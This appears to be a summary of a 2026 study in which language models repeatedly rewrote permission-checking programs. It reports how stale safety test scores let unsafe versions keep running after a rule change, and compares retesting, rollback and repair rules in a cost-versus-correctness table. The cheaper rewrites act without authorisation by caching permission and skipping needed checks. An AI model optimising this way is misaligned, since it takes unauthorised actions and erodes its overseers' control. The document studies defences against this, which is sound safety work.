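Zhang and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that had to check for permission before acting. The models usually tried to make the programs cheaper to run without allowing anything unauthorised. One way to do this was to remember that permission had been granted and reuse that answer until the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that someone further up the chain of authority could withdraw permission without changing the token. Programs that reused the earlier answer then acted without permission, while the original program, which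 checked every time, stayed correct.

The study compared 48 histories of this kind. When the system chose programs by their old test scores, it was still running an unsafe program after 100 edits in 22 histories, even though the archive in each of those histories also contained a correct one. Choosing by fresh tests removed all 22 failures. Independent tests with new combinations of events still found six unsafe programs among those chosen by fresh tests, compared with 24 among those chosen by old scores. Fresh tests therefore help only to the extent that they cover the right situations.

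A hall of fame is useful because it preserves past conditions, but an old safety score can be misleading for exactly that reason.

It also mattered which program the system retested. In another set of 72 histories, retesting only the program that the language model was about to edit left 22 unsafe programs running. Retesting the program that would run left none, as judged by the original tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to repair 42 unsafe programs, with two attempts per program. Both attempts failed in 14 cases across the two models. Keeping the current program in these cases left all 14 unsafe programs running, while restoring the original made all 14 safe. In a separate test, a rule change invalidated the original too. The safe response was then to pause, and the language model found a working repair within two rounds in all 24 histories.

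The starting point for repairs can also matter. Three other language models tried to repair 42 unsafe programs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty code, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of this difference came from Qwen3 Coder. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point.

To measure the drawbacks of these safeguards, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 histories under each rule for 12 rounds. A program counted as correct if it did all its permitted work and nothing unauthorised. The savings are reductions in running cost compared with the original program, and exclude the cost of testing.

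| Rule | Correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from round 4 | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, full tests from round 4 | 269 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 253 of 288 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 of 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

The drop from 60.9% to about 43% overstates the cost of safety, because some of the unsafe programs saved money by skipping necessary checks. Blocking unauthorised actions prevented all of them, but 35 programs still failed to do their permitted work correctly. If each version handled only one batch of work, the tests cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches per version, returning to a version that had passed the tests still saved about 35% overall.

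These results assume that the original program is correct and that the tests evaluate it correctly. A related experiment with airline and retail assistants did not establish that six rounds of revision made unauthorised actions more common, so the failures in the main experiments may depend on the kind of task.

Both 2026 studies mainly concern single agents. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the language model that edited the programs stayed the same, and the rules did not respond to what the programs did. In a group of agents that learn from each other, any agent's update could make the others' test results out of date. If ten agents each changed once a day, retesting all of them after every change would take 100 tests a day, and each test would need to include the current versions of the other nine agents.
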